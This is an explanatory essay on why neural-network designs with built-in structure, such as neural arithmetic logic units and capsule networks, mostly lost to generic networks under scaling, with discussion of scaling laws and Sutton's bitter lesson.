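# Why neural networks with built-in representational structure mostly failed to scale, and what that predicts for AI safety designs

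## Built-in structure, generic networks and how scaling is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples. Most designers choose only the network's overall shape and leave the rest to training, so nobody decides in advance what a given internal part will stand for. From about 2014 to 2021, many researchers instead built networks whose parts had assigned jobs: units for arithmetic, groups of units for the parts of an object, and memories that a network could write to and read back. Many of these designs did well on small tasks, but plainer networks with more data and computing power then outperformed most of them. Several groups working on AI safety now hope to build large models whose inner workings people can read, and the earlier attempts may offer evidence of how theirs will fare.

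### Networks, training and the transformer

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own *weights*, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. The results are the layer's *activations*, which form the input to the next layer. Training starts from random weights. A *loss* function measures how far the output is from the right answer. The training program uses calculus to find how the loss changes with each weight (the *gradient*), then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many examples.

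The generic network that matters most here is the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and which underlies today's language models. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Every layer then updates the vector at each position. It begins with *attention*, a learned lookup. From each vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, using weights that training has set. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

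Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Later positions get a score of minus infinity, and therefore a weight of zero, so a prediction can depend only on what came before it. In "the key to the cabinets is", the layer might give "key" most of the weight when it updates the vector for "is". After the lookup, each position's vector passes through two ordinary layers, which use the same parameters at every position.

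No designer assigned a meaning to any part of this. The arrangement also suits modern hardware. A recurrent network, the earlier standard for text, works through a sequence one position at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the positions of a training text at once. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in 3.5 days on eight graphics processors, and it beat the best earlier systems at English-to-German translation.

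### A list of objects or one undivided vector

A structured representation of a picture of a red apple beside a green pear might hold two vectors, one per fruit, each with its own shape, colour and position. A generic one might hold a single vector for the whole picture. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, use this pair of fruits to show what can go wrong with the single vector. If it has features for "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", all four are active, and they would be equally active for a green apple and a red pear. A network can avoid this by learning a separate feature for each combination, such as "red apple", but Greff and colleagues argue that the objects then no longer share a common format and become hard to compare.

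Their simplest remedy is a separate *slot*, or vector, for each object. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) presents a network that fills such slots without human labels. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. The slots begin as random draws from one shared distribution, and each then takes a weighted average of the features. For every feature vector, the weights across all the slots add up to one, so one slot's weight can rise only if the others' weights fall. After three rounds, the slots have usually divided the scene between them. On rendered scenes of up to six simple objects, the pixel groupings scored 98.8% on a standard measure of agreement with the true objects, compared with 60.4% for a version that filled the slots with ordinary layers.

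The line between structured and generic networks is less sharp than this contrast suggests. Greff and colleagues count the transformer's attention among the slot-based methods because it keeps a separate vector for each position. But those vectors belong to tokens, and after a few layers they hold whatever training has put there. *Generic* here describes a network whose parts have no assigned meaning and which people can train on almost any data.

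Generic networks also have built-in assumptions. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions to others before it has seen the data, a definition close to the one in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018). A fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every input, has a very weak bias. A convolutional layer, long the standard for images, has a stronger one. It processes small neighbourhoods and applies the same weights everywhere, which assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Battaglia and colleagues write that a bias often reduces the amount of data a learner needs but makes it less flexible, and that a bias poorly matched to the problem can make results worse.

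### What designers hoped for, and where they put the structure

Researchers wanted built-in structure for three reasons. First, they wanted networks to give correct answers outside the training range. Battaglia and colleagues wanted networks that could recombine familiar building blocks in new ways, and Locatello and colleagues made their slots interchangeable so that a model trained on six objects could run on ten, with extra slots. Second, they wanted networks to learn from less data, since a network that already separates objects does not have to learn from examples that objects exist. Third, they wanted *legibility*, which is how well people can tell what a model is computing and why. If one vector stands for the pear, an inspector knows where to look for the pear's colour.

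A larger training set compensates for inefficient use of data and leaves fewer cases outside the training range. More data and compute can therefore provide much of what built-in structure offered in these two respects, but it is not obvious that they also provide legibility.

Designers can place structure in the wiring, in the content of units or in the training loss. Wiring determines which parts connect and which share weights, as in convolutional layers and the slots of Locatello and colleagues, whose code doesn't specify what kinds of object the slots represent. Designers can go further and specify what a unit must stand for. A bird classifier might have a *concept layer* with one unit for "yellow beak" and another for "webbed feet", through which every prediction passes. Designers can also leave the wiring unchanged and add a penalty to the loss, such as one for every non-zero weight,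 to steer training towards some solutions over others. Real designs combine these methods. The yellow-beak unit usually gets its meaning from a loss term that penalises disagreement with human labels, so that meaning is only as reliable as the training.

### Scaling laws, offsets and exponents

Whether a design scales is a question about a curve, and a single score cannot answer it. Researchers train a family of models of increasing size, choose the best balance of model size and data for each budget, and plot the loss against compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. The points tend to follow a *scaling law*:

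L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−γ)

C is the compute, and L(C) is the loss the design reaches with it. L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, for instance because the next word of a text is never fully predictable. The rest is the *reducible loss*. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, it falls in a straight line. A sets the line's height, and the *scaling exponent* γ sets its steepness.

Suppose two designs have the same floor and exponent but differ in A. The worse one needs (A₁/A₂)^(1/γ) times as much compute to reach the same loss. This factor doesn't depend on C, so it is the same for small and large models. Such a *fixed offset* can still be large. With γ = 0.05, a design whose reducible loss is only 10% higher needs 1.1^20 ≈ 6.7 times as much compute to match the other. If the exponents differ, the factor changes with scale, and the design with the smaller exponent falls further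 behind as compute grows.

A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a structured design has a reducible loss of 2·C^(−0.04) and a generic one has 3·C^(−0.05). The structured design has the better constant but the worse exponent. The curves meet where C^0.01 = 1.5, which gives C = 1.5^100, or about 4×10^17 operations.

| Compute (operations) | Structured, reducible loss | Generic, reducible loss | Extra compute needed to catch up |
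|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 0.502 | 0.533 | generic: 3.3 times |
| 4×10^17 | 0.395 | 0.395 | none |
| 10^20 | 0.317 | 0.300 | structured: 4 times |
| 10^25 | 0.200 | 0.169 | structured: 70 times |

A laboratory that stopped training at 10^15 operations would correctly report that the structured design was better. The same design could not compete at 10^25 operations, which *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) gives as the budget of a modern training run.

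*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured error against the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech, and found that better architectures lowered the line without changing its slope (the exponent). That became the common view, although *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) has since measured a difference in exponent between transformers and an older recurrent design. Hestness and colleagues also found that with very small training sets, models do little better than guess and the straight line has not yet begun, so experiments at that scale give almost no information about the slope.

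Tuning also affects the comparison. When Chen and colleagues used a modified transformer with settings chosen for the standard one, the modification no longer improved the exponent. A fair test therefore needs equal tuning as well as equal compute. Unequal tuning can also favor the new design, because a researcher who tunes it for months but uses the rival's default settings will overrate it.

In these terms, a structured design *failed to scale* if, at equal compute, it fell behind a generic network as compute grew. If the task has no common loss, accuracy can be used instead. A design that trails by the same factor at every size has not failed in this sense, and a developer who wants legibility for the sake of safety may accept that disadvantage. If nobody ran the comparison, whether the design fails to scale is unknown. For example, Locatello and colleagues tested their slots with at most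 70,000 training images of simple objects, which leaves open what would happen with a thousand times as many. Designs can drop out of the literature because they lost or because researchers moved on, and these cases are hard to tell apart without looking closely.

### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known explanation of why built-in structure loses to more general methods comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton observes that computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers tend to work as though the supply were constant, which would make building in their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Doing so helps at first and is satisfying, but Sutton argues that in the long run such systems stop improving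 and even hold back progress, while search and learning continue to benefit from more compute. He concludes that designers should build in only methods for discovering structure and leave out their own ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

Sutton's evidence is historical. Chess programs that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game, and a similar shift happened in Go some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features. In terms of scaling laws, Sutton is describing performance curves that cross, with general methods overtaking those that rely on built-in knowledge as compute grows.

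Most of the argument rests on the claim that built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way, but four success stories picked in hindsight are weak evidence for it. The winning and losing programs differed in many ways besides how much human knowledge they contained. Sutton also gives two different reasons for the pattern. The technical reason is that human knowledge complicates a method and makes it less able to use more compute. The other is that researchers who work on one approach have less time for the other, which would leave many structured designs untried at scale, whatever their scaling exponents. Sutton grants that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other" and says only that they tend to in practice.

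Six days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human design had only moved elsewhere. Brooks's main example was the convolutional network, which people designed to treat an object as the same object anywhere in the frame. Brooks estimated that a network that had to learn this from data would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure, assemble the data sets and write the labels. Brooks argued that an honest comparison counts everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and electricity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks extended the list to the filters that split sound into frequency bands before a speech network receives it, the tokens that language models read, and the transformer itself.

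Separating human knowledge from computation is even harder with language models, because people wrote their training text. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this point in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton replied that such models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, doubts that the comparison with games applies to language at all. A program can generate unlimited games of Go by playing itself, but facts and linguistic patterns have to keep coming from people.

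Brooks is right that the structure did not disappear. Sutton's own essay acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. Those are assumptions about space and symmetry, which the same essay tells designers to leave out, and Sutton does not explain how to decide which assumptions to keep. Brooks accepted in 2025 that leaving as much as possible to learning had been critical in speech and vision, and that it had meant throwing out explicit models of phonemes, lines and shading. In these cases, designers dropped their lists of what the system should represent internally, and the structure they kept was mostly wiring and the input format. If that pattern is general, building in a layer of named concepts is riskier than building in a convolution, but a few successful cases cannot establish that the pattern is general.

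## Neural arithmetic units

Arithmetic is a favourable test for built-in structure because designers know exactly what the right structure is, whereas in vision they have to guess how a network should represent an object such as a pear. A network that follows the rules of arithmetic will also be right about numbers far outside its training data. Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) built a layer around those rules in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*. Other researchers then measured how often training finds the rules, a test that few structured designs have been given.

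### Fitting a range without learning the rule

Trask and colleagues first tested whether small networks could learn to output the number they were given. They trained networks with three hidden layers of eight units on numbers between −5 and 5, repeating this a hundred times for each of several non-linear functions. The networks learned the task inside that range. On whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, however, networks that used tanh (an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1) had a mean error of 494, close to the 500 they would get by always answering zero. Networks that replaced negative values with zero had a mean error of 84, and networks with no non-linear function had almost none.

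A tanh network adds up a fixed number of curves that all flatten out, so its output stops growing soon after the inputs leave the training range. Some setting of the weights would extrapolate well, but the training loss does not favour it over the many others that fit equally well between −5 and 5. Trask and colleagues wanted an inductive bias that would favour the setting that extrapolates.

### How the unit works

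The first component is an additive cell, the *neural accumulator*. It is a linear layer, a = Wx, with no non-linear function applied to its output. Its only unusual feature is that each weight comes from two trainable numbers, Ŵ and M̂:

W = tanh(Ŵ) · σ(M̂)

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so W always lies between −1 and 1. Both tanh and σ are flat at their ends, so many values of Ŵ and M̂ give weights close to −1, 0 or 1. A weight of 1 adds an input, −1 subtracts it and 0 leaves it out. With inputs (2, 3, 4) and weights (1, −1, 0), the cell computes 2 − 3 = −1. Anyone who knows this convention can read the formula off the weights, so the design should make the cell easier to interpret as well as help it extrapolate.

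The second component multiplies and divides. It uses the fact that adding logarithms multiplies the original numbers:

m = exp(W · log(|x| + ε))

This is the same as raising each |x| + ε to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. The small constant ε avoids the logarithm of zero. A weight of 1 now multiplies by an input, −1 divides by it, and 0 turns it into a factor of 1. The weights (1, −1, 0) from the example give 2/3.

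A *gate* chooses between the cells. It computes g = σ(Gx) from the inputs and its own trainable weights G, and the output is

y = g · a + (1 − g) · m

At g = 1 the unit adds or subtracts, and at g = 0 it multiplies or divides. The complete design is called the *neural arithmetic logic unit*, or NALU. In the original version, both cells share W. A single NALU cannot compute x₁ + x₂ · x₃ because it mixes addition and multiplication, but two in sequence can.

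Because tanh and σ only approach their limits, no finite Ŵ and M̂ give a weight of exactly 1. For example, Ŵ = 3 and M̂ = 4 give about 0.98. In the additive cell this does little harm, since the answer is 2% too low whether the inputs are 2 and 2 or 200 and 200. In the multiplicative cell the weights are exponents, so the relative error grows with the inputs. Two exponents of 0.98 turn 2 × 2 into 2^1.96 ≈ 3.89, which is 3% off, but they turn 200 × 200 into about 32,400 instead of 40,000, which is 19% off. A network can therefore be nearly exact on small training numbers and far off on large ones unless its weights are almost exactly right.

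### The first results

In the main test, a network received 100 numbers and had to add up two fixed stretches of them, then combine the sums with one operation. Trask and colleagues expressed each error as a percentage of an untrained network's error. Outside the training range, the ordinary network they chose for comparison had errors of 42.6% on addition and 10.1% on multiplication, while the NALU had errors of 0.0% on both and 0.7% on division.

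The cells also worked inside larger networks. In one task, a recurrent network learned to count how often each digit appeared in a series of ten handwritten digits. On series of 1,000 digits, the version with an additive cell had a mean error of 3.3, compared with 198.5 for a standard recurrent network. Another network learned to turn number words into numbers from only 169 examples, and adding a NALU cut its mean error on new examples from 29.4 to 0.41.

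Only part of the reported gain came from the arithmetic structure. On an image task that needed no extrapolation, Trask and colleagues replaced the last layer of an earlier network with an additive cell, and accuracy rose from 85.1% to 93.1%. In their controls, retraining the earlier design gave 88.1% and removing the constant term from its last layer gave 91.4%, so the special weights account for the remaining 1.7 points.

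### How often training finds the rule

A network can have a low average error whether it has learned multiplication or only a close approximation, and a single run does not show how often training succeeds. Instead of averaging error, Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, counted a run as successful if its error outside the training range was below that of a nearly perfect solution, one whose summing weights are each wrong by 0.00001. They ran 4,800 experiments of five million training steps each. For the main comparison, they trained on inputs between 1 and 2, tested on inputs between 2 and 6, and used 100 random starts per operation.

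| Operation | Full NALU | Matching cell without the gate | Linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 14% | 100% | 7% |
| Multiplication | 0% | 31% | not in this comparison |
| Division | 0% | 0% | not in this comparison |

A result of 0% in 100 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Even so, the complete unit was unreliable at every operation Trask and colleagues designed it for. On addition, plain linear layers did as well as the additive cell and passed after an average of 63,000 steps, compared with 490,000 for the cell.

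On subtraction, the additive cell passed in every run, while the linear layers passed in only 7%. Some of the linear layers' failures may have been close to passing, since the pass mark is very strict and Trask and colleagues had earlier measured a mean squared error of only 0.0007 for a linear network on subtraction outside the training range. Even so, the additive cell's reliable precision is an advantage, and it came from a very small amount of built-in structure.

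Networks could give correct answers without having the promised legibility. Madsen and Johansen also measured how far the worst weight in each successful network was from the nearest of −1, 0 and 1, a distance that can be at most 0.5. On addition, it averaged 0.23 for the additive cell and 0.25 for the linear layers. The test networks had two layers, and one layer can compensate for fractional weights in the other, so a network can add correctly even though its individual weights do not mean "add", "subtract" or "ignore".

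### Why training fails

*Neural Arithmetic Units* (Madsen and Johansen, 2020), published a year later by the same researchers, traced the failures to the unit's formulas. According to the paper, inputs near zero cause the worst problems. If ε is 10⁻⁷ and an input is zero, a weight of −0.5 produces a factor of about 3,200, and a weight of −1 produces ten million. The gradients contain the same factor, so they explode too. Inputs near zero are common inside a network because the usual methods for choosing starting weights aim for activations that average zero. The problem affects multiplication as well as division, because random starting weights are often negative and training has to move them past this region.

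The problem gets worse as the layer gets wider. For a multiplicative cell with H inputs, Madsen and Johansen estimate the average output at the start of training as

(1 + ½ · Var(W) · log(|x̄| + ε)²)^H

where Var(W) is the variance of the starting weights and x̄ is the average input. Suppose x̄ is zero, ε is 10⁻⁷ and the variance is only 0.01. Each input then multiplies the expected output by about 2.3, which makes it roughly 4,000 for ten inputs and 10³⁶ for a hundred. A design that trains acceptably with two hidden units can be untrainable with ten, and ordinary networks have thousands.

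The gate causes a different failure. The gradient that reaches each cell is multiplied by that cell's share of the output, so a cell that the gate has shut out receives almost no signal, even if it was the right choice. Madsen and Johansen observed that the cells settled early in training and that the gate then moved to one or the other almost at random, whatever the task required. If ten outputs each had a random gate, all ten gates would be right in about one run in a thousand.

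The gate also depends on the inputs, although the choice of operation should not. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, illustrate this with the inputs (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Because the sigmoid satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), a gate that gives addition 99% of the weight for the first pair gives it 1% for the second.

The multiplicative cell takes the absolute value of each input before the logarithm, so it loses the signs and computes −3 × 2 as 6. The formula for the weights also makes training harder. At the start, tanh(Ŵ) is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the expected gradient on the weights is zero. The formula's curves are flat near the intended values, so the gradients shrink as a weight approaches them. The loss has no term that favors whole-number weights, and weights can stall between whole numbers.

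### Repairs that gave up flexibility

Madsen and Johansen replaced the NALU with two separate units. Their *neural addition unit* is a linear layer whose weights the training program clips to the range from −1 to 1 after each step. They added a penalty to the loss, equal to the average over all weights of

min(|W|, 1 − |W|)

The penalty is zero only when every weight is −1, 0 or 1. It starts after a delay so that each weight can first move to the correct side of one half.

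The *neural multiplication unit* has weights between 0 and 1, and its output is the product over all inputs of

W · x + 1 − W

A weight of 1 makes the factor equal to x, and a weight of 0 makes it equal to 1. The unit uses no logarithms or absolute values, so it preserves signs and doesn't explode when inputs are near zero. Slightly imprecise weights also cause smaller errors than in the old cell when the inputs are large. With weights of 0.98 instead of 1, the unit computes 200 × 200 as about 38,400, which is 4% off, compared with 19% for the old cell. The relative error stays near 4% however large the two inputs become. The errors are larger than the old cell's when the inputs are well below 1. With the same weights, the unit computes 0.1 × 0.1 as about 0.014, which is 39% off, compared with 10% for the old cell.

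On the same test, the multiplication unit passed in 98% of multiplication runs, while linear layers and an ordinary non-linear network passed in none. The addition unit passed in every run on both addition and subtraction. On addition, its weight furthest from a whole number was off by 0.00003 on average, so its weights were readable. The built-in structure was clearly better for a network that has to multiply real numbers exactly and has nothing else to help it.

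The repair worked by removing options. The new units have no gate to choose between addition and multiplication, so a person must decide in advance where each unit goes. When Madsen and Johansen put a gate between the repaired units, success fell to 62% on multiplication and 37% on addition. The multiplication unit also cannot divide. In a control experiment, they kept the old logarithmic formula but restricted its weights to between 0 and 1, which rules out division. This change alone raised success on multiplication from 31% to 100%. The new product formula helped in networks with more hidden units, where the logarithmic versions failed.

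Every model failed at division in every run. The original scores had obscured how poorly division worked. The NALU's mean squared error rose from 0.06 inside the training range to 0.29 outside it, but Trask and colleagues reported relative errors of 5.3% and 0.7%. The percentage fell because the untrained network used as the baseline did about 35 times worse outside the range.

Madsen and Johansen connected the multiplication unit to an image network and trained the two together to multiply handwritten digits, with no labels for the individual digits. The combination sometimes produced the correct product even though the image network's outputs did not match the digits. The image network could output 81 for a picture of a 9, and a weight of 0.1 in the multiplication unit would turn this back into 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. An inspector who took the image network's output to be the digit would be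 mistaken. An extra penalty prevented such outputs, but removing it hardly changed the success rate, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

### A simpler benchmark

By 2021 the NALU had several successors, but their inventors had tested them on different ranges, numbers of runs and measures of success. Mistry and colleagues compared these successors on the easiest version of the task, in which one module receives two numbers and must combine them. They used nine training ranges and 25 random starts for each.

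The addition unit passed every time on addition and subtraction. The multiplication unit passed every time on seven ranges, but in only 68% of runs on numbers between −1.2 and −1.1. No module solved division on all nine ranges, and the original NALU solved it on none. A version called iNALU has separate weights for the two cells, a correction for lost signs and automatic restarts when training stalls. It divided perfectly on three ranges of positive numbers, but never on a range that included negative numbers. Even the addition unit became unreliable on some ranges when Mistry and colleagues added eight irrelevant inputs. They question whether modules that are unstable on their own can be expected to train properly inside larger networks.

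These results don't measure scaling exponents, because nobody plotted the units' loss against compute. The NALU already had trouble on problems with only two hidden units. Its designers understood the task correctly, and its formula could express the right answer, but gradient descent rarely found it. More compute might have helped by allowing more restarts, but a developer cannot restart a large model every time one small part of it settles on the wrong operation.

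### Language models and number encodings

No published large language model appears to contain a NALU or one of its successors. Mistry and colleagues list applications that include predicting vehicle paths, counting cells in images and estimating program running times, but no large language models. In some of the systems they review, the unit received a recurrent network's internal state instead of plain numbers, and they doubt that it was doing arithmetic. They also cite a hardware study that found a NALU built for addition would take up 17 times the chip area of a digital adder.

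Work on such layers continues on a small scale, for instance in *The Domain Mixed Unit* (2025). The closest design inside a large language model is probably the Integrated Gated Calculator (*IGC*, 2025), a module that emulates a calculator within Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. It computes an answer in a single pass, without calling an outside program. The developers added it to the already trained model, then trained the combination further on artificial examples. Most language models have no such module. They use external tools, long written calculations or internal methods that emerge in training. Examples of these internal methods include the trigonometric method described in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) and the circular arrangement of numbers reported in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025).

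A newer approach builds structure into the input and leaves the model to learn operations such as addition and multiplication in training. Language models usually receive a long number as several tokens, split at points that may have no arithmetic meaning. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, instead represent each number as one token built from its bits in the standard floating-point format. The format uses one bit for the sign, a group of bits for the power of two and another group for the remaining factor. For example, it stores 6.5 as +1.625 × 2².

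With this encoding, Kreitner and colleagues found that even small language models learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly. They argue that it could spare models from writing out calculations in long chains of text, which limit how long a problem they can solve. The NALU also required numbers in a special form, with one unit holding each value, but it fixed the possible operations as well, and this caused most of its failures. An encoding avoids the choice between an addition cell and a multiplication cell, because an ordinary network does the computing. The results from small models do not show whether the encoding would still help a large model that can call a calculator.

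## Capsule networks

Designers of vision networks know some geometry they can build in, though no rule as exact as multiplication. When a face tilts, its nose and mouth tilt with it and keep their places relative to the rest of the face. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had written about such hierarchies of parts since 1979, and in 2011 he and two colleagues proposed the *capsule* as a building block for representing them. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) turned the proposal into a network that could compete with convolutional networks on small images.

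### A vector for each part

A capsule is a group of units whose activations form one vector. The vector's length, which is always below 1, gives the probability that a particular part or object is in the picture. Its direction gives the *pose* (position, size and tilt) and other properties such as pen-stroke thickness. If the part turns, the direction should change to match while the length stays the same. This matching change is an example of *equivariance*, which means that transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way.

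Sabour and colleagues argued that convolutional networks handle viewpoint inefficiently. Sharing weights across the image handles shifts in position, but not rotation, scaling or shearing. To handle those too, a designer has to add feature detectors or training images, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of ways the view can vary. A capsule network would instead learn one matrix relating a nose's pose to its face's pose, and the same matrix would work from every viewpoint.

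The design was also meant to be legible. For each picture, the active capsules and the links between them would form a *parse tree*, like a diagram of a sentence's grammar, showing which parts make up which object. But the design required a strong assumption, which Sabour and colleagues state openly, that each location has at most one instance of any given type of part.

### Routing by agreement

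A part can belong to different wholes in different pictures, so fixed connections cannot determine which whole it belongs to. Sabour and colleagues choose the connections for each picture with a procedure called *routing by agreement*. In a toy example, the picture shows the letter T. The lower layer has one capsule for the vertical bar and one for the horizontal bar, and the upper layer has capsules for T and L.

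The network first multiplies the output uᵢ of each part capsule by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ for each possible whole. The result is a *vote*, a prediction of the whole's pose from the part's pose:

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

In a simplified example, each vote has two numbers, the second of which represents height in the picture. The horizontal and vertical bars are positioned as they would be in a T, so both votes for T are (2, 0). The votes for L conflict because the horizontal bar would be the foot of an L high in the picture, giving (0, 2), while the vertical bar would belong to a lower L, giving (0, −2).

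Next, the network decides how to divide each part's output among the wholes. It keeps a score bᵢⱼ for every pair, starting at zero, and turns the scores into *coupling coefficients* with a softmax:

cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)

Each part's coefficients add up to one, so in the first round each bar sends half its output to T and half to L. Each whole then adds up its weighted votes and *squashes* the sum, which keeps the direction but brings the length below 1:

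sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ

vⱼ = ‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²) · sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖

For T the sum is (2, 0), and squashing shortens it from 2 to 0.8. For L the votes cancel, so the output is zero. In the last step, the network measures how well each vote matches the whole's output, using their scalar product, and adds the result to the score:

bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + vⱼ · ûᵢⱼ

Each bar's score for T rises by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and its score for L stays the same. The network then applies the softmax again to the new scores.

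| Round | Share of each bar's output sent to T | Length of T capsule | Length of L capsule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0 |

Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds. With only one, the shares stay even and agreement has no effect, so the one-round version is a useful control. The scores start afresh for each picture, while the matrices are learned through ordinary training. The loss pushes the length of the correct digit's capsule above 0.9 and the lengths of the others below 0.1. A second term penalises errors made by a small additional network that redraws the picture from the correct capsule's vector alone.

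### The results of 2017

The network for handwritten digits was shallow. A convolutional layer fed 1,152 *primary capsules* of eight numbers each, and routing connected these to ten digit capsules of sixteen numbers each.

| Test | Capsule network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits (MNIST), error | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| Pairs of heavily overlapping digits, error | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Distorted digits (affNIST), accuracy | 79% | 66% |

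The capsule network used for single digits had 8.2 million parameters, compared with 35.4 million for the comparison network. For the test on distorted digits, Sabour and colleagues trained both networks only on shifted digits and stopped when each scored about 99.2% on undistorted ones. The 13-point gap on distorted digits therefore suggested that the capsule network was better at handling new viewpoints. Its vectors also looked readable, because changing one number in a digit's vector and redrawing the picture often changed a single aspect of the digit. One of the sixteen numbers almost always controlled the digit's width.

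Their own controls already raised doubts about the routing mechanism. On single digits, the capsule network beat the convolutional network by only 14 test images out of 10,000. Without the redrawing penalty, which the convolutional network never had, the capsule network's error was 0.34% with one round of routing and 0.35% with three. Routing helped more clearly with overlapping digits, where going from one round to three cut the error from 7.5% to 5.2%.

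Photographs were harder for capsule networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, roughly what convolutional networks had achieved when researchers first tried them on it. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the varied backgrounds, since a capsule network does better when it can account for everything in the picture. They expected capsule networks to need many more small insights before they could outperform convolutional networks, which were already highly developed.

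### Looking for the parse tree

Follow-up work did not scale capsule networks beyond small data sets. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) asked whether the parse tree existed at all. They trained 121 architectures, 81 for AffNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10, with one to eight routing layers. The network they examined most closely, which they trained ten times, was for AffNIST. It had 16 capsules in each of its first four layers and ten in the last.

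If the links form a parse tree, they have to change with the picture. To measure this, Mitterreiter and colleagues recorded a capsule's coupling to each of its n possible targets over many pictures and took the standard deviation. They divided it by that of an ideal router, which sends everything to one target at a time and uses all n equally often:

√( (1/n) · (1 − 1/n) )

This ratio, averaged over the targets, is 0 if the routes never change and 1 for the ideal router. They multiply the average by n and interpret the resulting score as the number of targets actually used. The last column below adds a reference point, n/√(n − 1), the score of a capsule that sends everything to one of two targets, using each half the time.

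| Routing step | Working targets | Measured score | Score for switching between two targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 to 2 | 14.9 | 4.50 | 4.0 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 7.0 | 1.72 | 2.9 |
| Layer 3 to 4 | 5.9 | 1.79 | 2.7 |
| Layer 4 to 5 | 10 | 3.78 | 3.3 |

Routing in the middle layers varied less than it would in a capsule that only switched between two targets. Mitterreiter and colleagues call this routing almost static and attribute the greater variation in the last step to the classification loss, which acts directly on the final layer. Routing on CIFAR-10 varied even less.

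The capsules themselves did not behave like part detectors either. A capsule's length should stay the same when the picture rotates or shifts, but the lengths before and after matched less as the transformation grew stronger. Every primary capsule was active for every picture, so its activity could not indicate whether a part was present. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that no parse tree forms.

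### Dead capsules

The table lists working targets because many capsules had stopped working. Mitterreiter and colleagues call a capsule *dead* if its length stays near zero for all pictures. In the same network, 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer were dead. In a deeper network, 29 of the 32 capsules in one layer were dead, so all the information used to tell ten digits apart passed through three vectors. That network still classified 84% of the distorted digits correctly, which suggests that the three working capsules carried a mixture of information, as the units of a generic network do.

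Training cannot easily revive a dead capsule. Because a vote is the product of a matrix and a capsule's output, the gradients are

gradient for Wᵢⱼ = (gradient for the vote) × uᵢ

gradient for uᵢ = sum over j of (gradient for the vote) × Wᵢⱼ

The gradient for a capsule's matrices is small when the capsule's output is small, and the gradient for its output is small when the matrices are small. Once the output and the matrices are both close to zero, neither changes much. Capsules in the final layer avoid this because the loss acts directly on their lengths, however short they are.

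The same equations hold for ordinary layers, so they are better at explaining why dead capsules don't recover than why they die in the first place. The more likely cause of death is the softmax in the routing, which divides a fixed amount from each part among the wholes, so some wholes can end up with almost nothing. In a transformer's attention, the softmax is applied over what each position receives, so those weights add up to one. Mitterreiter and colleagues argue that attention therefore avoids the problem.

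Using more than two routing layers, which should have allowed richer parse trees, made the networks less accurate. The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78% with one routing layer, 79% with two, 69% with four and 43% with six.

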